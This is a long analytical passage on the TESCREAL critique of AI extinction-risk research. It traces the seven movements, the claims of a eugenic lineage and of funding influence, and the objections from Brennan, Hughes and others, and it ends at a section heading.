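# The TESCREAL critique and the funding of AI extinction-risk research

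## What the TESCREAL critique says and who makes it

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced it in 2023 to name what they regard as a single family of ideas, with a common ancestry, overlapping members and a few very rich backers. They hold that this family explains both the race among companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and the seemingly opposite fear that such a system will kill everyone. Gebru, Torres and other critics charge that the movements' beliefs and money have made human extinction a central worry of AI research and policy, to the detriment of people whom AI systems already harm.

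### The seven movements

Transhumanists want people to use technology to expand their abilities. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay against the acronym, gives the examples of indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation and extraordinary mathematical skill. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a June 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres describes the same aim less kindly, as creating a superior new race of "posthumans". The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but the modern movement formed only in the late 1980s. Its best-known philosopher is Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

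Transhumanists first organised under the name Extropianism, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The movement's leading figure, Max More, looked forward to boundless growth in intelligence, order and lifespan. Extropians trusted free markets more than governments to bring this about, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of Gebru and Torres's work. Its successors have mostly absorbed the movement, and Torres keeps the E in the acronym because Extropianism helped form them.

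Singularitarians expect technological progress to reach a point, the Singularity, beyond which people can no longer follow it. In the most influential version, an AI system begins to improve itself, and each improvement speeds up the next. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of predictions about AI, dates the self-conscious movement to the 1980s and 1990s, when the exponential growth of computer hardware encouraged such forecasts. The movement later went out of fashion but strongly influenced how technical experts think about AGI. Its representative figure is Ray Kurzweil, the Google researcher whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045.

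Cosmism, in the modern form that Gebru and Torres mean, extends the programme to the whole universe: people merge with machines, upload their minds, spread among the stars and re-engineer space-time itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, set this out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. (An older Russian cosmism goes back to the late nineteenth century.)

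Rationalism here means the community around the forum LessWrong, not the philosophy of Descartes and Spinoza. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forum in 2009, and its members use probability theory and the study of cognitive bias to reason better. AI preoccupied them from early on. Yudkowsky had already started an AI institute in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expects AGI to kill everyone on Earth if companies build it under anything like present conditions.

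*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's definition of effective altruism (EA) as a research field and social movement. Its members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then try to act on the answer. MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford in 2011. The movement first focused on global poverty. Some members chose to "earn to give", taking highly paid jobs to donate the surplus. The most famous of them was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022.

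Longtermism grew out of effective altruism in the 2010s, and Torres dates the word to 2017. For MacAskill, its most prominent advocate, it means treating efforts to improve the distant future as one of the main moral priorities of the present day. Because future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, longtermists give great weight to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

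Gebru and Torres call these seven a "bundle". In the Truthdig essay, Torres describes transhumanism as the bundle's backbone and longtermism as its "galaxy brain". Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later, more loosely, as anyone with links to more than one of the seven. Torres's examples are Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Bankman-Fried, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

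People on this list, and others whom Torres places near them, disagree sharply about the danger of AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a while put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, thinks doom is very unlikely and calls developing AI a moral obligation. Yudkowsky would stop its development by force if necessary. Torres treats "accelerationists" like Andreessen and "doomers" like Yudkowsky as two camps within one worldview, because both hope for the same technological utopia and differ mainly over how likely humanity is to die before reaching it.

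### AI ethics and AI safety

The critique is also part of a dispute between two research communities. People in AI ethics study the harms AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and pollution. People in AI safety have historically asked how to keep a system more capable than its makers from causing a catastrophe. Much of their technical work is called alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The names don't clearly distinguish the communities, since ethicists also want safe systems and many safety researchers now study deployed ones. The communities differ in which harms they put first and, to a large extent, in who their friends and funders are.

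In a 2023 public conversation with Torres, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled that about a decade earlier many AI researchers laughed at warnings like Musk's, and that she could work in the field without much contact with the people who gave them. She said this changed as companies trying to build AGI, first DeepMind and then OpenAI, brought researchers in deep learning (the technique behind today's systems) together with founders and investors from the seven movements. Later, some of the most eminent deep learning scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began giving such warnings themselves.

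The two sides have criticised each other sharply since then. At the same event, Gebru complained that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he treated them as minuscule beside his own. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, once answered a question about harms such as biometric surveillance by saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter"; Globaia reproduces the remark from Gebru and Torres's paper. From the ethics side, *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, asks whom the field intends to save and concludes that the humanity in the movements' utopias does not include Black and marginalised people.

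### From the first essays to the acronym

Gebru came to the argument from the ethics community. She worked on algorithmic bias, co-founded Black in AI and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she lost that job in a dispute that she links to her warnings about large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose research includes work on the exploited workers behind AI systems.

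Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of Western thought about human extinction, worked on existential risk as a longtermist for years and wrote in 2023 of having taken part in the TESCREAL movement "over the past decade". At the Truthdig event, Gebru asked what had led to the break, and Torres gave three reasons. One was reading scholars who were not white men. Another was studying population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the value of bringing more people into existence, and finding the arguments behind longtermism weaker than Torres had hoped. The third was the history of utopian movements that had become violent.

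Torres made that break public in two magazine essays in 2021. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, in Current Affairs, opens with an interview in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two institutes on existential risk, said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. Torres found the remark perplexing and blamed the moral theory behind it. Torres argues that longtermists reduce morality to a numbers game, which trivialises past atrocities and gives them an excuse to play down future ones. In *Against longtermism*, in Aeon, Torres described having published a whole book in defence of longtermism before coming to see it as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

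Both essays targeted a philosophy, but Gebru turned to a research field and its funders in "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", which Wired published in late 2022, shortly after FTX collapsed. DAIR's reading list, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, includes the article among the main texts of the critique.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru responded within days in a joint statement with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, her co-authors on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. As Gebru later summarised it at the Truthdig event, the statement drew attention to harms already under way: synthetic text was polluting the supply of information, companies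 were exploiting some workers and trying to displace others, border authorities were using AI against refugees, and face recognition errors were leading to false accusations of crime.

By then Gebru and Torres were writing a paper together on a subject Gebru had proposed, the influence of eugenic thought on the pursuit of AGI. They kept having to introduce people at length. A sentence about Bostrom, for example, had to explain that he is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement, anticipates the Singularity, is a close colleague of the leading modern cosmist, has ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Many other people needed similar introductions. Torres proposed the acronym to avoid the repetition, putting the letters in roughly the order in which the movements appeared. By June 2023 the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat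 had all used or investigated the word. The journal First Monday published the paper in April 2024 as "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence".

### The First Monday paper

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. As a result, they say, many of the eugenicists' attitudes, such as racism, ableism and sexism, remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the people responsible evade accountability.

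The TESCREAL critique relies on three kinds of evidence, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Anuja Jaiswal's 2025 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and the financial ties between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. From this evidence, the critique concludes that the seven movements have four properties in common. They share ancestors and members. They tell a story of utopia and apocalypse that resembles religious teaching about the end of the world. Discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ persist in them. They also have great influence in the technology industry, partly through billionaires who subscribe to the ideas or to the accompanying vision of the future.

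Opponents of the thesis sometimes overlook its limits. Gebru and Torres do not claim that everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and they accept that some researchers may not notice how close their own views are to these. They also include commercial motives in their explanation. In the Truthdig essay, Torres says that Microsoft and Google "of course" want profit, and presents the ideologies as an equally integral part of the explanation.

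They recommend that researchers work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, and stop trying to build an all-knowing system. This argument comes from engineering and does not depend on the history of eugenics. To test whether a product is safe, an engineer has to know what people will use it for and what they should not use it for. A system that is supposed to do anything has no such specification. Even its builders disagree about what it is. Among the definitions that Globaia collects, OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term "artificial general intelligence", describes a computer with the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person.

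Gebru and Torres illustrate the trouble this causes with Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematics problems, among other tasks. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

Gebru and Torres add that the pursuit of general systems takes resources away from well-defined ones. They cite Lesan AI, a start-up that does machine translation for Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer reported that investors had withdrawn because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models perform poorly in those languages. Gebru and Torres therefore want the field to stop pursuing general systems. This goes well beyond the pause letter, which asked for a delay in developing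 more powerful systems.

### The argument in five steps

The paper is about why people build AGI. The case against the funding of extinction-risk research draws on it, but also on the essays, on talks and on other writers. Put in order, that case has five steps:

1. **The movements share an origin and an aim.** All seven descend from eugenics by way of transhumanism, and all look forward to a future that advanced technology, above all AGI, will make radically better.
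2. **Their ethics ranks extinction above present harms.** If almost everyone who could ever live would live in the far future, then even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction counts for more than relief for people who suffer today.
3. **Rich adherents pay for work on extinction risk.** Technology and cryptocurrency fortunes support the institutes, grants and careers that the subject depends on.
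4. **The money shapes the research field.** Researchers take up the questions that donors care about, and those with other priorities find it harder to do their work.
5. **Attention and regulation turn from present harms.** The press and lawmakers discuss a hypothetical catastrophe, and companies escape responsibility for what their products do now.

Gebru and Torres argue at length in First Monday that the seven movements share an origin and an aim. According to Globaia's outline of the paper, the third section covers the history of eugenics, and the fourth covers the movements and what they have in common. The paper also discusses the ethics of longtermism, but Torres's sustained attack on it is in essays from 2021 and 2023.

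The paper also traces funding, mostly for companies that set out to build AGI. The largest sums that Globaia lists from it are investments in and pledges to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the same backers invested early in DeepMind. A smaller part is for organisations that work on extinction risk, such as gifts to MIRI and a grant to the Center for AI Safety from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest grant-maker in effective altruism. Gebru and Torres see little need to separate the two kinds of funding, because they regard the promise of utopia and the warning of apocalypse as two sides of the same coin.

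The claim that money shapes research comes mainly from Gebru's Wired article and her talks. At the Truthdig event, she said there was a time when nobody in AI had to accept TESCREAL ideas to get funding. Adherents of those ideas, she said, were now at the forefront of the funding and of the largest new companies, and she felt that they were preventing her from doing her job.

The sixth section of the First Monday paper contends that a company which presents AGI as a safety problem can pose as humanity's guardian while it releases unsafe products, and that the pursuit of AGI diverts resources from more useful research. Torres criticised extinction warnings more bluntly in May 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published an open letter on extinction risk with many prominent signatories. In comments recorded in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), Torres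 argued that elites care about extinction because it would affect them too, and that marginalised groups lose either way, because AGI might kill them along with everyone else, or the effort to prevent that might absorb the resources while their own problems go unnoticed.

Other writers have since connected research funding to which questions get attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) discusses the money that philanthropists, governments and companies commit to alignment research alongside the questions it sees losing attention. It argues that when people treat AGI or superintelligence as destiny, controlling that technology becomes humanity's most urgent question, ahead of democratic governance, planetary boundaries and corporate accountability.

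## Whether seven movements share one origin and one aim

Gebru and Torres group the seven movements together on the basis of two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that eugenics gave rise to transhumanism, and transhumanism to the rest. The second is that people in all seven movements want roughly the same future. Either claim could be true without the other, since movements can diverge from a shared origin or reach the same aim independently.

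### From Galton to the Extropians

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. Jaiswal explains that Galton's followers pursued it both by getting people with desirable traits to have more children (positive eugenics) and by stopping the "unfit" from having any (negative eugenics). In the United States negative eugenics became law, and state authorities sterilised more than 60,000 people over the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres call all this first-wave eugenics and date its decline to the 1970s.

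Julian Huxley connects first-wave eugenics with transhumanism. He predicted in 1936 that eugenics would become part of the religion of the future, and he was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. His 1957 essay "Transhumanism" argued that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, something only scattered individuals had done so far. Much of the essay is about freeing people from poverty and ill health so that they can develop their abilities, but Huxley also wanted a policy to curb population growth, and he put the quality of people before their quantity. This historical link is well supported, since Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" and was a convinced eugenicist at the time.

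The next link, from Huxley to the Extropians, is weaker. Globaia dates transhumanism as a movement to the late 1980s, and Huxley left no transhumanist organisation for Max More and the Extropians to inherit thirty years after his essay. Their politics also differed, since Huxley believed in economic planning and the Extropians opposed government interference. They shared the idea that people should take over from natural selection and direct their own development.

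Gebru and Torres fill the gap with a second wave of eugenics, which they say began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other biotechnology made it conceivable to change people within one generation instead of breeding them selectively over many. Its advocates usually leave the decision to individuals and parents, and deny that their views are connected to the prejudices of the first wave. Gebru and Torres doubt this denial and present the TESCREAL bundle as an example of the second wave. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, an essay from July 2026, Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" because the old eugenicists wanted to perfect the human species, while transhumanists want to leave it behind.

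Whether the label fits depends largely on what eugenics means. If it covers every deliberate attempt to improve inherited human traits, then most transhumanists are eugenicists, as are a couple who screen their embryos for Tay-Sachs disease, but most transhumanists are not eugenicists if the word means that the state decides who may have children. Philosophers call the version that leaves the choice to parents "liberal eugenics", and some of its defenders use that name themselves. Because the label alone proves little, Gebru and Torres have to show that the movements inherited the attitudes of earlier eugenicists as well as the idea, and as evidence they cite what people in the movements have said about race and IQ.

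### From the Extropians to the longtermists

Torres holds that everything else in the acronym derives from Extropianism. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* offers good evidence of this for the middle of the acronym. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, the two most influential singularitarians, both took part in the Extropian movement, and an Extropian coined the word "singularitarian". Yudkowsky later hired Ben Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, at the institute that is now MIRI. Goertzel popularised the term AGI, which he got from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky also started the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and Torres credits this conference with enabling DeepMind to get its initial funding from Thiel.

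Bostrom belonged to the same circle. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in 2002 he published "Existential Risks", the paper that introduced the term.

Effective altruism fits this lineage less well, and Torres gives two accounts of its origin. In the body of the essay, Torres writes that it emerged out of Rationalism, but in a footnote revises this to say that both movements came directly out of transhumanism. The evidence in the footnote is that Toby Ord, before co-founding effective altruism, wrote an article with Bostrom defending transhumanism and took a job at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Torres also points out that the institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that Nick Beckstead, whom Torres counts with Bostrom as a founder of longtermism, was active on LessWrong.

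All of these ties are real, but effective altruism also has another origin. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued since 1972 that people in rich countries ought to give far more to the poor. In 2007, two people who had worked at a hedge fund started GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. People who joined effective altruism because of Singer or GiveWell did not get their ideas from the Extropians. One of GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky, later came to think that AI might make this the most important century of all, and Torres lists him among the believers. But he came to that view through charity evaluation, which suggests that part of effective altruism reached these ideas from a different starting point.

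Torres partly concedes this. The essay includes effective altruism mainly because, Torres argues, nobody can understand longtermism without it, and people in Silicon Valley often say "EA" when they mean longtermism. A historian could fairly include effective altruism because longtermism developed within it, but that connection is a poor basis for conclusions about a member who joined to buy malaria nets.

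### Overlapping people

Gebru and Torres base the grouping on more than shared descent. They also argue that the movements have people, discriminatory attitudes and a vision of the future in common.

The overlap among leading figures is the best documented of these. It extends well beyond Bostrom and Yudkowsky to the companies building the most advanced systems. An encyclopedia entry by Torres links the bundle to every one of those companies, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026). Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman has also put tens of millions of dollars into longevity research and suggested that humans will be the first species to design its own descendants. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

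Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a good example of how far back these influences can go. A New York Times profile of him, published in November 2026, opens with a night in 2007 when he talked to a friend at Princeton about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) discusses the profile under a heading that calls Amodei a TESCREAList. The profile also describes his involvement in effective altruism and Rationalism, so he clearly meets Torres's looser definition, which requires links to more than one of the seven movements.

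Such biographies show that a fairly small group of influential people read the same books and knew each other. They don't show that the group acts or even votes together. The billionaires whom Gebru and Torres name as subscribers to the ideologies or to the techno-utopian vision include Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving. Musk and Andreessen backed Donald Trump in 2024, while Moskovitz has been a large donor to the Democrats. Torres nonetheless writes that many TESCREALists are on the right and offers the commentator Richard Hanania's phrase "Tech Right" as a synonym. That description fits some of the named billionaires much better than others.

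### Discriminatory attitudes

Gebru and Torres maintain that the attitudes behind first-wave eugenics are pervasive in the TESCREAL community. Jaiswal reports that, as evidence, they quote key figures, point to support for Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, and trace the movements' preoccupation with IQ back to the early eugenicists.

Some of this evidence is damning. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. His published work also echoes the fear among Galton's followers that the less able were outbreeding the more able. "Existential Risks", a founding text of the field that studies extinction, has a short section on "dysgenic pressures", in which Bostrom considers whether civilisation could fail because intellectually talented people have fewer children.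 He plays the danger down because IQ scores have been rising and he expects genetic engineering to arrive long before any such trend could matter.

"Pervasive" is harder to support because it is a claim about thousands of people, and quotations from a few prominent ones can't show how common an attitude is among the rest. One reader who commented on Torres's July essay complained that it gives many sources for the posthuman hopes but none for its charge of racism and sexism, although Torres admits in the same essay that the acronym was meant for people the two authors consider "deeply problematic (racist, sexist, etc.)". The First Monday paper does give sources, but the complaint still points to a real problem. The acronym is used both to describe a set of beliefs about the future and to accuse the people who hold them of prejudice, and evidence that they hold the beliefs doesn't show that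 they are prejudiced.

### A shared vision of the future

Torres begins the July essay with an imaginary party in Silicon Valley, meant to show what the movements have in common. The 17 guests are based on real people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They argue into the night. Some want to build superintelligence at once, while Yudkowsky's double wants a halt until researchers know how to give it human values. Some expect to upload their minds to computers, while Thiel's double would rather keep an immortal biological body. A couple would be content for machines to replace humanity.

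Torres is more interested in what the guests at the party agree on. They all believe that someone should eventually build a superintelligent machine and that the Singularity is near. They want conscious posthuman beings to spread through the universe and harvest the energy of the stars, and they expect a utopia of abundance and immortality if things go well. Torres finds the same themes in the movements' founding documents, including More's "The Extropian Principles", Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity", books by Kurzweil and Goertzel, and Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia".

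Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, argues that Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" to cover anything that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans, so that failing to develop the necessary technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. This reading is close to the early literature, closer than defenders of the movements sometimes allow. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists four classes of disaster, and one of them, "crunches", covers futures in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. Many later writers speak more vaguely of losing humanity's "potential", and a person can worry about that without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

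Other observers have noticed the pattern independently, so it probably exists. The astrophysicist Adam Becker wrote of an "ideology of technological salvation" at the core of the technology industry's worldview and, Torres says, Becker did so before coming across the work on TESCREAL. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff calls something similar "The Mindset". But a reader can accept these descriptions without tracing the pattern back to Galton, so they support the claim that the movements share beliefs but add little evidence that they share an origin.

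Gebru and Torres compare this vision to religion. Brennan objects that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. The philosopher Karl Löwith made a similar comparison in 1949, arguing that the modern belief in progress, including Marxism, was Christian hope in secular form. Because the comparison also fits Marxists and Victorian liberals, it does little to distinguish these seven movements.

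### Beliefs and the premises of a conversation

Brennan's essay is the most useful reply to the grouping because it accepts so much of it. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree on little, but Brennan thinks their disagreement depends on shared assumptions: that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very soon, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant who heard American politicians argue would notice how much they take for granted, such as elections and the right to criticise rulers, and would need a term like "liberal democracy" to make sense of it. "TESCREAL" can similarly help an outsider who reads Yudkowsky or Andreessen without having heard of transhumanism.

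Brennan argues that Torres goes wrong by treating the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists accept that advanced AI is dangerous without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Many people in the technology industry, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of the seven movements.

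By October 2023, the writer R. U. Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, had raised the same doubt in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, asking Torres whether many people accept the whole bundle (Sirius, 2023).

Brennan's objection establishes that partial believers exist, but Brennan gives no figures for how common they are. Torres doesn't deny that they exist. The July essay says that the seven communities are distinct, that not every effective altruist is a longtermist or a Rationalist, and that Torres wouldn't count some effective altruists as TESCREALists. Complaints that Gebru and Torres think all TESCREALists hold identical views therefore get their stated position wrong.

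In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, however, Torres writes that effective altruism in the context of Silicon Valley means longtermism, and that longtermism is just libertarian transhumanism plus expansion into space, on a utilitarian foundation. A reader who saw only those lines would get the picture that Brennan objects to.

Torres's own past may partly explain this. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) reports having been an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019, and presents its worldview as "what I believed when I was a member". Torres also worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Torres therefore has first-hand knowledge that few critics have, but also seems to have held the beliefs as a package, and may for that reason overestimate how many others do.

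### Whether opposite policies matter

Brennan also points out that Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. If the TESCREAL grouping includes both positions, it can hardly explain either.

Torres answers in the July essay by comparing a different pair, Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon, the accelerationist who posts as "Beff Jezos". Verdon wants superintelligence as soon as possible and doesn't mind if it replaces humanity, as long as it is conscious and spreads through the cosmos. Yudkowsky wants a shutdown now, but only until researchers solve the alignment problem. After that, he too wants superintelligence and a civilisation of posthumans among the stars. Torres quotes him as once saying that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who care about each other and enjoy life, he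 would "ultimately make that trade-off". The only significant difference Torres sees remaining is that Yudkowsky insists that the machines adopt human values, so that people like him can survive into the utopia.

This shows that the two men have similar long-term hopes. But their one remaining difference is enormous, because it determines whether governments should shut down the largest AI companies or let them continue, and whether the people now alive get to live. Torres describes the disagreements at the party as "relatively small variations" on a single vision, but they include a former xAI employee's opinion that nobody should object if our "worthy successors" kill every human on Earth, which most people would not consider a small variation.

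Torres also asks readers to imagine a map of ideologies on a wall, six feet by four. From close up the seven movements have separate places, but from across the room they merge into one spot, with Gebru and Torres more than five feet away. The image is helpful, though perhaps not in the way Torres intends, because the distances on such a map depend on what the mapmaker measures. Yudkowsky and Verdon are close together if the map shows what people hope for in a million years, but if it shows what they want governments to do next year, Yudkowsky is far from Verdon and close to Torres, who, as Brennan points out, supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent.

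Torres attributes members' insistence that the movements differ to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of people with much in common to exaggerate what divides them. That may well be true of some members. But if agreement between the movements counts as evidence for the bundle and disagreement is dismissed as vanity, no disagreement could count against the claim that they belong together.

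The grouping is therefore about as useful to an intellectual historian as "liberal democracy" is in Brennan's analogy. But the later steps of the case against extinction-risk funding are about who pays for what and which laws people lobby for, and a category that contains both Yudkowsky and Andreessen is of very little use in predicting either.

### The left-wing transhumanists

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh dispute the critique's history of these movements. Hughes, a sociologist who once led the World Transhumanist Association, has long argued for a social-democratic transhumanism. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", published in 2023 by a transhumanist think tank that Hughes runs, he and Sennesh call the critique a left-wing conspiracy theory. They argue that it lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets and leaves out the left's own tradition of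 hoping that technology will remake human life.

The left-wing tradition of transhumanism is older than Huxley's word "transhumanism". In 1924 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a society that grows most of its children outside the womb. Five years later the physicist J. D. Bernal wrote about colonies in space and human brains in mechanical bodies. Both men were Marxists for much of their lives. Their books contain a good part of what Torres calls the Silicon Valley worldview, without the libertarianism that Torres puts at its core. That makes it harder to argue that the Extropians' politics and technological hopes naturally go together.

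A left-wing pedigree doesn't clear transhumanism of eugenics, however. Eugenics had many supporters on the left in the early twentieth century, among them the Fabian socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb, and Huxley himself was no conservative. If anything, this history cuts against both sides. Eugenic ideas were so common among educated people of that period that a great many later movements could trace some ancestor to them, and the eugenic ancestor becomes less distinctive the more of them there are. (Whether a bad ancestor would discredit an idea is a separate question.)

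Torres finds the charge of conspiracy theory "risible" and calls the TESCREAL thesis "a descriptive claim about which ideologies have given rise to the Silicon Valley worldview". Torres adds that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before any article or interview had explained the concept, and relied on a few social media posts. Torres is right on the main point. A conspiracy theory claims that people are planning something together in secret, whereas Gebru and Torres describe overlapping beliefs and friendships, even if unflatteringly, and work mostly from published books, open conferences and public grants.

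Torres sometimes goes further. *AI Safety, Explained* opens with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, which brought a great deal of press coverage to the dangers of superintelligence. Torres attributes the publicity to "what appears to be a coordinated effort" among TESCREAL people, but a genealogy of ideas can't show that people coordinated. Hughes and Sennesh missed the evidence in the First Monday paper because they wrote their essay early, but that doesn't answer their complaint that the philosophies are incompatible.

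### A name for the Silicon Valley worldview

Partly in response to such objections, Torres has changed the criteria for who counts as a TESCREAList. Under the 2023 definitions, it was someone who endorsed most of the bundle or had links to more than one of the movements. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres says a TESCREAList must hold a "posthuman eschatology", the view that people ought to create one or more new posthuman species, whether machines that replace us or transformed versions of ourselves. Torres notes that Gebru may see this differently.

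This is an improvement. It excludes effective altruists who care only about malaria, and AI researchers who fear extinction but have no desire for anyone to be uploaded. It also gives critics something definite to check.

Torres's new definition has a drawback, which a reader of the essay spotted immediately. If the wish to create posthumans unites these people, English already has a word for them. One commenter suggested "posthumanist", and Torres replied, reasonably, that academics use that word for something completely different. Another suggested "transhumanist", which fits the new definition almost exactly, so the other six movements in the acronym add only the history.

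In a social media post on 15 September 2026, reproduced in *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres defined "TESCREAL" more simply as "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview" that also highlights where the worldview came from. A TESCREAList is just someone who accepts that worldview. On a generous reading, this answers the objection that the seven movements are different, because one name can cover people who disagree, as "Romanticism" does for poets.

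Torres's claims about how many people accept the worldview have become very broad. The November 2025 interview with Jacobin (2025) attributes the vision of digital beings replacing biological humans to "many Silicon Valley leaders". By the following July, Torres was writing that nearly everyone in the Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't call themselves one for the same reason that nobody announces a belief in a round Earth. One commenter on *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* guessed that the true share was 5 to 10 per cent of adults in Silicon Valley, and under 20 per cent even among employees of technology companies. Both estimates are guesses, since Torres gives no count either. And if Torres defines the worldview as whatever nearly everyone in Silicon Valley believes, the claim that nearly everyone there accepts it is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

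The July definition makes the circularity easy to avoid. Someone could ask a sample of engineers and investors whether humanity ought to create a posthuman species, without mentioning transhumanism or any other label. If most said yes, Torres would be right about Silicon Valley, even if few of them had read Bostrom. If one in ten said yes, the worldview would belong to a minority, but it would still matter a good deal because that minority includes people who run the leading AI companies.

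Torres's claim about causes is harder to test. In the July essay, Torres challenges sceptics such as the philosopher Seth Lazar to explain the race to superintelligence exhaustively without mentioning all seven ideologies, and says this is impossible. That may be true, but an exhaustive explanation has to mention everything that played any part, including video games, because the chips on which researchers first trained large neural networks were made for gamers. That doesn't make gamers part of the movement. Cosmism is the clearest example of the problem. Goertzel matters because he spread the term AGI and employed one of DeepMind's founders, and he could have done both without writing *A Cosmist Manifesto*. To show that the ideologies drive the race, Torres would need evidence that the companies would have behaved differently without them. Altman's remarks about Yudkowsky are such evidence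 for the founding of OpenAI. But the expectation of profit explains at least as much as the ideologies do about why investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars since.

Hoping for posthumanity does not by itself lead anyone to fund research on extinction. Andreessen shares the hope, but he thinks doom is very unlikely and wants to build AI faster. To put preventing extinction ahead of other good causes, a person needs a view about how likely extinction is, and usually also a moral theory about how much possible future people count.

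## How longtermist ethics ranks extinction above present harms

Bostrom worked out much of longtermist ethics, and his definition of existential risk already contains part of it. The term covers both extinction and the loss of humanity's potential, which Bostrom defines in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) as its potential for "desirable future development".

### Catastrophes that kill nobody

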